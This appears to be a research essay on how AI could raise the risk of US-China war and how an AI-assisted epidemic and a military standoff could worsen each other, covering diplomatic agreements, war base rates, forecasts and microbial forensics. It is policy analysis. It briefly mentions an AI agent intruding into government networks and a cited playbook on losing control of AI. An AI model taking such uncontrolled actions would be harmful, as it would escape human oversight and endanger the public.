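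In ordinary times, an intrusion alone is unlikely to start a war, since rival governments hack each other constantly. On 4 December, The Times of Israel's *Chinese-linked hackers said to be behind recent security breaches* (2026) cited a New York Times report that hackers tied to China had probably used an advanced AI tool to enter American government systems, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. At the time, President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping were preparing to meet within days.

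The danger is greater in a crisis, when officials already expect an attack and an intrusion seems to confirm it. Several people could still stop the escalation. The company could shut down the agent, Chinese investigators could admit that they don't know its purpose, and China's leaders could disconnect the affected network before doing anything that would harm the United States. A direct call between the governments would help most, if the Americans knew what had happened and the Chinese answered.

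### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have reached three understandings on these dangers since 2024. None is a treaty, and none sets a penalty for breaking it.

| Date | What they agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Whether AI may provide the warnings and advice behind that decision |
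| September 2026 | To hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side has to report |
| November 2026 | People should be involved in military decisions that use AI | What counts as involvement or as a major military action |

Xi reached the first understanding with President Biden in Peru. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House said the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's official summary made the same point. The statement committed neither side to inspections or further talks. American law also calls for human control of nuclear decisions.

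The promise was probably easy to make, since neither leader wanted to give up this power. It was still useful, because each now has some reason to believe that the other is not planning an automatic launch system. But it would not have prevented the danger in 1983, when the Soviet Union already left the decision to people and a machine gave them false information.

The incident channel, which Trump and Xi agreed on in Washington in September 2026, comes closer to dealing with mistakes. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between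 our two systems" and expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A company would also have to inform its own government quickly, or officials would have nothing to report. Even then, the other side might not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

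The newest understanding is the broadest and the least certain. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Bessent described their agreement on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview, one that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that no "major military operation" should begin without a person being involved.

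These are very different promises. Under the first, a person would have to take part in every decision to fire at a target AI had selected. Under the second, a president could order a war and let machines choose all the targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult anyway, because a rival can see a missile hit but can't see whether a person approved the shot.

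VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the meeting. China's account was also vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention military decisions. Without an agreed text, either government could later deny that it had promised anything specific.

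Both countries are also giving AI a larger military role. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in September plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability had not passed when Frudd wrote in November.

On the day they met in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also joined Russian President Vladimir Putin in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). The declaration repeats a long-standing principle and does not restrict any weapon or AI system.

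The two militaries are doing more practical work together. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that American and Chinese defence officials had met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss crisis communications. A second group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The two sides were making slow progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed about it. Rules for ships and aircraft could give officers on both sides some practice in explaining an accident to each other, though they would not settle what an AI intrusion meant.

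## How likely a great-power war is, and how much AI adds

AI could lead to war through preventive attacks, threats to nuclear forces or misread incidents, but none of this shows how likely a war is. Forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Great powers have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that people get quite different base rates from the same history.

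### How often great powers have fought

A great power is a state that is strong enough to fight any other state and has interests far beyond its own region. The United States, China and Russia qualify today. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* adds that India should qualify at some point this century if current trends hold. This matters for long forecasts because a fourth great power would raise the number of pairs that could fight from three to six.

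In a great-power war, at least two great powers fight each other directly. The usual threshold is 1,000 battle deaths. Russia's war in Ukraine does not count because Ukraine is not a great power, and the Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969 killed too few people to meet the threshold.

On this definition there have been about nine great-power wars since 1815: the Crimean War, the wars among France, Austria and Prussia in 1859, 1866 and 1870, the Russo-Japanese War, the First World War, the Soviet-Japanese fighting of 1939, the Second World War and the Korean War. Some people leave out the Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other, because China was then poor and had no nuclear weapons.

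The Korean War ended in 1953, and 73 years without another could easily happen under several different rates:

| Yearly chance of war | One way to arrive at it | Chance of 73 years without a war | Chance of a war in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Assume nuclear weapons have made war much rarer | 69% | 2.5% |
| 1% | Count only the two world wars since 1815 | 48% | 4.9% |
| 2% | Assume two great-power wars a century | 23% | 9.6% |
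| 4.3% | Spread all nine wars over the years since 1815 | 4% | 20% |
| 6.5% | Use only the years from 1815 to 1953 | 0.7% | 29% |

The last row is hard to believe, and the one above it is doubtful. The long peace is only weak evidence for choosing among the first three rows, even though the third implies four times as much danger as the first. Starting the count in 1953, just after the last great-power war, also makes the record look more peaceful than an earlier start would.

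Laplace's rule is a common way to estimate the rate of an event that hasn't occurred in the record. It adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without, which gives 1 in 75, or 1.3% a year. This estimate leaves out everything before 1953 and everything we know about why states fight, but it is a reasonable starting point.

### Whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war between great powers has become much less likely, partly because trade and democracy have spread and fewer people now accept conquest. If he is right, we can learn little about the present from wars before 1945. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller replied in *Only the Dead* (2019) that the statistics do not show a lasting decline in states' willingness to fight.

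In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset tested whether the peace since 1945 is unusual enough to need an explanation, using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. According to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), a new war began every 1.91 years on average, and battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War.

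Clauset found that a model in which the underlying odds of war never change could produce a record like this one. In his model, wars above a given size are only a little over three times as common as wars at least ten times that size. Enormous wars are therefore rare but not anomalous, and they come in irregular clusters with long gaps between them. A few decades without one are not unusual.

Clauset told Nautilus, in *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the number and size of wars alone could show that the pattern of war had changed. A model that also included who was fighting, where and why might show a change sooner.

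This is a good reply to the claim that the statistics prove Pinker right, but it doesn't show he is wrong. If a real decline would take another century to detect, Clauset's test would probably have given the same result today whether or not the danger fell in 1945. His data also cover all wars between states, most of them fought by countries without nuclear weapons.

Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III?*, takes a position between the two. He calculates that if the risk of war had stayed constant, there would have been only a 21% chance of a peace this long, which he takes as some evidence that the risk has declined. He also thinks nuclear weapons have made war more destructive and globalisation has made peace more profitable. These reasons are probably better evidence of a decline than the statistics. But nuclear weapons may have made great-power wars both rarer and much worse,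 in which case a lower base rate would not mean fewer expected deaths.

### Forecasts of war and nuclear use

A forecast can use information that a base rate leaves out, such as tension over Taiwan, but many well-known predictions don't include a probability. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a "significant chance" of a great-power war this century, which could mean 10% or 50%. AI Frontiers notes that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, compared with 12 minutes after the Cuban missile crisis, but the clock doesn't measure probability, so the danger isn't necessarily eight times as great.

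Surveys can be just as easy to misread. In late 2024, the Atlantic Council asked 357 experts about the following ten years. About 40% expected a world war, 48% expected someone to use a nuclear weapon, and 65% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force. These figures are shares of experts, not probabilities, so we can't turn them into yearly rates. If every expert raised their estimate of the chance of a world war from 45% to 55%, the share expecting one would go from 0% to 100%.

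In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts on nuclear issues and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%.

*Can a war cause human extinction?* lists Clare's personal estimates of the chance, by the end of the century, of a direct conflict between great powers (about 45%), a war at least as bad as the Second World War (10%), and a war that causes human extinction (1%). He therefore expects most great-power wars to stop well short of the worst outcomes.

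*Composite model* (2026), a personal web page that is not a reliable source, reports that the forecasting website Metaculus gives much higher probabilities, 35% for a third world war by 2050 and the same for a nuclear detonation. The label "nuclear detonation" doesn't make clear whether a test explosion would count.

We can convert a probability p over n years into a yearly probability with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n), which assumes every year is equally dangerous.

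| Source | Event | Forecast | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare, 2022 | Direct great-power conflict | 45% by 2100 | 0.8% |
| Clare, 2022 | War at least as bad as the Second World War | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over ten million people | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
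| Metaculus, relayed by *Composite model* | Third world war | 35% by 2050 | 1.8% |

The estimates differ mostly because they are for different events. Russia could use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine without starting a great-power war, and the United States and China could sink each other's ships without either using a nuclear weapon. But the experts and the superforecasters answered the same question, so the fivefold gap between them is a real disagreement.

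The assumption that the danger is the same every year is weakest for Taiwan, where an attack depends on the Chinese government's plans and how ready its forces are. A Taiwan conflict becomes a great-power war only if the United States fights. To illustrate with invented numbers, if China had a 2% chance of attacking in a given year and the United States had a 50% chance of joining the war if it did, the chance of a US-China war over Taiwan that year would be 1%.

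An estimate of between 0.5% and 2% seems reasonable for the yearly chance of a war of any size between great powers. That is several times most estimates of the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic, though many of these wars would kill fewer people than a bad epidemic would.

### What a war over Taiwan would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's yearly output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, had earlier estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Much of the damage would come from losing the Taiwanese factories that make most of the world's advanced computer chips, and losing them would also slow AI development.

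*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses a range of $1 trillion to $10 trillion for the economic impact of a Taiwan conflict. It measures severity by economic impact so that it can compare very different ways of losing control of AI on one scale, but this leaves out the value of the lives lost. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would add $10 trillion, doubling the top of the range. A nuclear exchange could kill many times that number.

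The range also doesn't account for the probability of war. At a 1% yearly chance, a $10 trillion war has an expected cost of $100 billion a year, excluding deaths. If AI doubled the chance, that would add another $100 billion a year, so even a fairly expensive effort to prevent the increase would be worthwhile.

### Six ways AI could contribute

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six hypotheses in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

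1. **Shifts in the balance of power.** AI gives a state a large military or economic advantage, and its leaders see an opportunity for aggression. They would have to trust that the advantage would work in a real war, which is difficult to test.
2. **Preventive war.** A state attacks because it fears that a rival is about to gain such an advantage. Burdette's separate study of artificial general intelligence also found this unlikely.
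3. **Cheaper aggression.** If drones replace soldiers and weapons cost less, leaders may be readier to fight. This applies best to wars against weak countries. Against a nuclear power, the main cost is retaliation, which drones do little to reduce.
4. **Unrest at home.** AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders start a foreign conflict to redirect people's anger. Unrest can also keep a government too busy to fight, and AI has not yet had a clear effect on overall employment.
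5. **Accidents.** An AI system takes a military action that nobody intended, which starts a crisis or makes one worse.
6. **Distorted decisions.** AI gives leaders false information or very aggressive advice, and they miscalculate.

The researchers conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis communications provide further protection.

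The conclusion is well supported, but "unlikely" covers a wide range of risks, including a yearly chance of 1%, which would still be alarming. The word "directly" also limits the conclusion, because AI could make a war over Taiwan more likely without being its main cause. The first three hypotheses depend on government decisions made over months or years, which gives diplomats time to work. Accidents and bad advice could cause damage within hours, so leaders' usual caution offers less protection against them.

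Slovic and Lin are more worried about the last hypothesis. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that current AI could amplify people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. This is compatible with RAND's conclusion, since a real danger can still be unlikely to happen.

An AI error may already have caused one close call. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) relays a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the mistake "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since navies can stop foreign ships without starting wars. But if the account is accurate, a chatbot's error led the US military to prepare to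 act against a nuclear power.

### How much of the risk comes from AI

There seems to be no model of AI and great-power war comparable to Righetti's model of biological attacks. Righetti could multiply the number of people capable of an attack by the share who would try, but whether a war starts depends on how a few governments react to each other. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), criticizes claims that AI causes instability for relying on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative war games. The crisis simulations by Rivera, Payne and their colleagues don't fill the gap, because they measure how language models behave, not how often governments go to war.

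In Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), Oliver Guest wrote that AI makes nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely. This is one researcher's guess, but it is the closest thing to an estimate. He attributed roughly 45% of the increase to threats to countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, 30% to letting AI make launch decisions, 20% to leaders having worse information, and 5% to autonomous conventional weapons.

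If the chance of nuclear war over those 30 years were 10% without AI, AI would raise it to 13% by Guest's estimate. He used no formal model and did most of his reading in early 2022, so the estimate predates today's language models. He also assumed that AI would not transform the world, so the estimate excludes the rapid progress that worries people most.

The effect of a 30% increase or a doubling in the rate of war depends on the starting rate. The table shows the chance of at least one war in five years, using invented rates and multipliers.

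| Effect of AI on the yearly rate | Starting from 0.5% a year | Starting from 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| 1.3 times | 3.2% | 12.3% |
| 2 times | 4.9% | 18.5% |
| 5 times | 11.9% | 41% |

Doubling the rate adds 2.4 percentage points in the first column and 8.9 in the second. People who agree about AI can therefore disagree about how much danger it adds, because they disagree on whether Pinker or Clauset is right about the underlying rate of war.

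A single multiplier can also hide how much of the risk comes from an unlikely scenario. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion that makes war ten times as likely, and a 90% chance of slower progress that makes it 1.1 times as likely. Starting from 0.5% a year, the overall chance of war in five years is about 4.7%, close to what doubling the annual risk would give. But nearly half of that comes from the intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible would get only 2.7%.

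The multiplier could be below 1 if AI helped governments recognise false alarms or understand a rival's intentions. Guest mentions an article, co-written by NATO's director of nuclear policy, which argues that AI could make nuclear deterrence more stable, but Guest was not convinced. Much depends on how governments use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that the risks countries take in adding AI to nuclear systems depend on their beliefs about AI's progress as well as the progress itself.

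Someone who predicted the chance of a world war in 2026 had probably already considered AI, so applying any of these multipliers to such a recent forecast would count AI twice. A base rate from before modern AI avoids this problem but misses everything else that has changed.

A better approach would be to ask the same forecasters for the chance of war if AI progress stalls and the chance if it accelerates, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for epidemics. Even then, AI might not account for the whole difference between the two estimates. Governments that distrust each other are more likely both to race to build AI and to fight, so war could be more common when AI progress is fast even if AI did nothing to cause it.

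## How an epidemic and an international crisis could worsen each other

An AI-assisted epidemic and a great-power war could also have a common cause. A sudden jump in AI capabilities might give more people the skills to make a virus and, in the same few months, convince a government that its rival was about to gain a large lead. The Federation of American Scientists points out that AI may raise threat, vulnerability and consequence together. Multiplying separate estimates for the two shocks can therefore underestimate the chance of both.

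### How a common cause changes the odds

The table uses invented probabilities for a five-year period. It assumes that neither disaster affects the other, so the jump in capabilities is the only link between them.

| | Chance of this case | Epidemic | War | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities jump | 20% | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| No jump | 80% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.025% |
| Overall | 100% | 1.4% | 8% | 0.22% |

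If the two disasters were independent, the chance of both would be 1.4% × 8%, or about 0.11%. Their common cause, a jump in AI capabilities, doubles that chance. Someone who learned only that an AI-assisted epidemic had happened should raise their estimate of the chance of war from 8% to about 16%, because capabilities would probably have jumped.

One disaster could also help cause the other. If an epidemic doubled the chance of war, the chance of both would rise to 0.44%, which is still less than one in 200. The common cause slightly lowers the chance of at least one disaster, from 9.3% to 9.2%, because the two happen together more often.

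An epidemic and an international crisis would probably do more harm at the same time than a decade apart, because each would use up resources a country needs to respond to the other. Intelligence agencies would have to find out who released a virus while also watching a rival's missiles. Hospitals full of epidemic patients would have few beds for wounded soldiers, and a war over Taiwan would interrupt shipments of medicine and protective equipment from Asia.

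The same few officials would also have to handle both the epidemic and the international crisis. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which relays a Washington Post article, reports that about 30 biosecurity specialists worked in the White House at the end of President Biden's term. The White House now relies on a small group that includes two CIA employees, an Air Force physician and a part-time RAND employee. In a military crisis, their home agencies might want some of them back.

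An epidemic could also make war less likely. The political scientist Barry Posen argued in 2020 that pandemics promote peace because they make every side pessimistic about its military prospects. That spring, COVID-19 infected more than 1,000 sailors on an American aircraft carrier and kept it in Guam for weeks. Posen's argument is strongest if both sides are about equally ill. A government whose forces were sick while its rival's seemed healthy might feel vulnerable, and it would wonder why its rival had fewer infections.

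### An outbreak during a confrontation

Suppose the United States and China are in a standoff over Taiwan when hospitals near an American naval base in the Pacific start admitting people with an unknown lung disease. Laboratories can usually read the virus's genetic sequence within days. The sequence is enough to start designing tests and vaccines, but it may not reveal whether the disease came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attack.

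The president has to act before anyone knows where the outbreak came from. Commanders want to move ships out of port before more sailors fall ill, and to put other forces on alert to replace them. Reporters ask whether China is responsible. An intelligence agency makes an early, low-confidence judgement, and somebody leaks it without the caveat. Meanwhile, China closes its borders and isolates its missile crews. Any government might do that, but American officials could take the quick response as a sign that China knew the outbreak was coming.

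The standoff also changes how people interpret evidence. Suppose officials would normally give a new disease a 2% chance of being a rival's attack, and they then find a clue that is ten times as likely if there was an attack as if there wasn't. Their estimate should rise to about 17%, so they should still think an attack unlikely. But if the standoff had led them to start at 20%, the same clue should raise their estimate to about 71%.

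A false accusation of a biological attack could be very dangerous. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, for example, allows nuclear retaliation for an attack with any weapon of mass destruction, including biological weapons.

Still, the president would have good reasons to wait. A deliberate Chinese attack is unlikely, because the disease would probably spread to China too. A virus can make crews ill but can't destroy silos or submarines, so the United States could wait for months and still be able to retaliate, whereas a missile warning leaves only minutes to decide.

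### What microbial forensics can establish

Microbial forensics uses laboratory evidence, especially genetic evidence, to trace where a pathogen came from. The times in the table are rough judgements based on past cases.

| Question | Likely time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Days | Samples may be poor |
| Did someone alter it? | Days to months | Some alterations leave no recognisable trace |
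| Which laboratory did it come from? | Days to years | Databases leave out many of the laboratories that matter |
| Who released it, and was it deliberate? | Years, or never | A genetic sequence contains no evidence of intent |

Scientists make many small choices when they engineer DNA, and AI can learn to recognise a laboratory by them. In a 2021 competition, the best system picked the right laboratory out of more than 1,300 in 81.9% of cases, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025). Researchers at MIT had earlier predicted the correct country of origin out of 33 more than 75% of the time.

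These results are impressive but come from plasmids, small DNA molecules that laboratories routinely engineer and share. Few engineered pathogen genomes are public, so these methods would probably work less well on a virus. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms hardly appear in the public collections, and a secret laboratory wouldn't appear at all. If there were a 50% chance that the responsible laboratory was in the database, a system that remained 81.9% accurate for laboratories in the database would identify the right one about 41% of the time.

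A skilled attacker might also plant false clues. Most of these systems can't explain their answers, so a government that used one to accuse a rival would be asking other countries to trust a result they couldn't check. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article recommends more transparent systems and predicts that investigators will also need intelligence and evidence about how the disease spread.

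Even a perfect genetic match can show where a strain came from without showing who released it. In 2007, British investigators took only days to link an outbreak of foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease, to a research site at Pirbright. But two organisations there worked with the same strain, and the investigators never established for certain which one had let it escape.

The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters took much longer, although the investigators had good samples and no foreign government obstructed them. The FBI closed the case in 2010, concluding that the army researcher Bruce Ivins had acted alone. Homeland Security Newswire's *25 Years After Amerithrax* recounts that an earlier suspect, Steven Hatfill, received a large settlement after being falsely accused, and that an independent scientific review found the evidence against Ivins insufficient to establish that he was responsible.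 If the FBI had been investigating a foreign government during a crisis, a similar early mistake could have had much worse consequences.

George (2023), in *Statement for the Record*, told Congress that the United States lacked "a plan and apparatus" for determining how biological events begin. She directs the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which called in July 2026 for investment in forensics and attribution. A later summary of the commission's work, in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, describes the country as "still not fully ready" to determine who was responsible for an attack. It warns that AI could design agents that evade existing attribution methods, but expects AI to help investigators as well.

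### The dispute over COVID-19's origin

About seven years after the first known cases, nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from an animal or from a laboratory accident. American intelligence agencies disagree, and most have low confidence in their conclusions. In 2021, Chinese and international scientists judged a laboratory accident extremely unlikely in a joint study, but the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) said the question needed more investigation. China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase of the study. In 2025, a WHO expert group said that China still hadn't provided important data.

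Governments accused each other of causing the COVID-19 pandemic before its origin was known. In March 2020, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and American officials soon suggested that it came from a laboratory there. When Australia called for an independent inquiry, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley within weeks, officially for unrelated reasons. President Trump cited the WHO's handling of the pandemic when he ordered the United States to leave the organisation in 2025. That reduced cooperation in the body that would coordinate the response to the next outbreak.

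The United States and China were already in a trade war, so we can't tell how much of the damage to their relations came from the dispute over COVID-19's origins. The dispute didn't bring them close to a military conflict, but there was no military standoff at the time, and American intelligence agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. An outbreak might be much more dangerous if the agencies disagreed about that.

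China's refusal to share data is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks. A government that had caused an accident would want to hide its laboratory records, but an innocent one might too, if it feared embarrassment or had military secrets in the same building.

### Suspicion of secret weapons programmes

Governments have reason to be suspicious. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military cause until 1992.

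Defensive research looks similar to offensive research because scientists often need a dangerous organism to test a vaccine against it. AI makes the two harder to tell apart by moving more of the work onto computers, where satellites and inspectors can see little of it. UNN reports that the Pentagon is using AI to analyse billions of possible antibody changes, partly to counter biological warfare. Better antibodies would protect Americans in an epidemic, but a suspicious rival might wonder whether the United States wanted to protect its own troops before releasing a pathogen.

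Anthropic faced the same problem with the five cases it found among its own users. In one, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026), a grant application described its researchers as civilians although the work had links to a military institute. An intelligence agency that found such an application might have to advise its government without learning what the researchers intended.

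Governments have also started to compete for biological data. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2026), describes a Chinese gene bank that combines large datasets with a government-controlled system for analysing them and making DNA. The United States has restricted exports of some laboratory equipment to limit the data its rivals can produce. Each country can defend its policy as a precaution, but its rival may see that policy as preparation for something worse.

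### Verification talks in 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and no formal system for checking compliance. Negotiations on a legally binding addition to the treaty stopped in 2001. In 2022, the members set up a working group to consider verification and six other subjects.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the group's August 2026 meeting in Geneva. On the opening day, several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in private talks, and the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification. But by the end of the week, delegates had settled almost all of the list of topics that future verification talks might cover, and had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft report.

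A deal is further off than that percentage suggests. The group works by consensus, so one country can block the report, and the agreed paragraphs bind nobody if the report fails. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that countries remain deeply divided over export controls, because some want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep the right to deny it.

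Even if adopted, the draft would only set up another working group to discuss a verification system, and delegates still disagreed about whether the result could be legally binding. They scheduled their last five days of negotiation for 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

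In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls proposals for an international agreement on using AI to create biological weapons "disconnected from reality". He may be right about AI, since an inspector can't easily tell what someone has asked a model to do. But agreeing in advance who would investigate a suspicious outbreak is a smaller task. According to CBW Events, some delegates have wondered whether a different forum would work better. One obvious choice is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and would cover investigations of alleged use.

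### How smaller wars could add to both dangers

The confrontation that makes an outbreak so dangerous could begin with a smaller conflict, such as a civil war or proxy war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) questions the usual assumption that these conflicts matter much less for catastrophic risk than great-power conflicts. It examines whether they make great-power war more likely, and whether they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and from losing control of AI.

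One model of great-power war multiplies the rate of smaller conflicts by the chance that great powers join opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that nobody defuses it. The model doesn't include numbers, but invented ones show how much diplomacy matters. Suppose there are 60 conflicts a year, great powers back opposite sides in 5% of them, 2% of those create pressure to escalate, and diplomats defuse 95% of the cases that do. The yearly chance of great-power war is then 0.3%. If diplomats defuse only 90%, it doubles to 0.6%.

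Kempkey and colleagues worry about this step. During the Cold War, leaders often had hours to decide and could hold back the groups they armed. AI could shorten that time and spread convincing false information during a crisis, though it could also improve early warning.

No Cold War proxy conflict became a direct war between the superpowers, which is the main evidence against the view that such conflicts risk escalating that far. Proponents of this view reply that the danger was high and that people managed it, sometimes barely. They cite, among other evidence, 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems from 1977 to 1984, but those alarms are weak evidence about proxy wars. The Korean War is a better example because it began as a civil war and grew into a great-power war by most definitions.

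The evidence on terrorism is thinner. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, and cartel members have reportedly gone to Ukraine for drone training. But the attacks increased before those reports, and the reported training was in flying drones. A war zone is a poor place to learn virology, so this is weak evidence about deliberate epidemics. However, war can certainly make an epidemic harder to stop. Armed groups repeatedly attacked health workers during the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo.

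Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that they judge only whether smaller wars raise or lower each risk, not by how much, and that every pathway depends on smaller states or armed groups getting capable AI. They regard loss of control as the most speculative of the three. They don't estimate the risk from great-power conflict, so they can't show that the risk from smaller wars is within a factor of ten of it, which is the possibility they set out to examine. Their case for more research is convincing, but it doesn't justify adding a particular number to any forecast.

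### When a shared threat brings cooperation

Rivals sometimes work together against a disease. In 1958, the Soviet Union proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox. The Soviets donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967. The work continued through the Vietnam War, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Neither superpower had to trust the other much, because both gained from eradication and anyone could see whether the cases were disappearing.

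Smallpox was unusually well suited to cooperation because it was an ancient disease that nobody could blame on a rival, an effective vaccine already existed, and the campaign had years to succeed. COVID-19 also threatened everyone, but its origin was disputed and vaccines were scarce at first, and governments spent much of the pandemic blaming each other and competing for supplies. Cooperation on health also did little to limit weapons. The Soviet military was secretly producing smallpox as a weapon while Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate it.

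A suspicious outbreak during a standoff would resemble COVID-19 more than smallpox, and leaders would have days instead of years to respond. They would be more likely to cooperate if they had already agreed to exchange samples and let outside scientists visit. The United States and China could use their new AI incident channel to arrange the exchanges and visits, but only if they decided beforehand that an outbreak of unknown origin counts as an incident.
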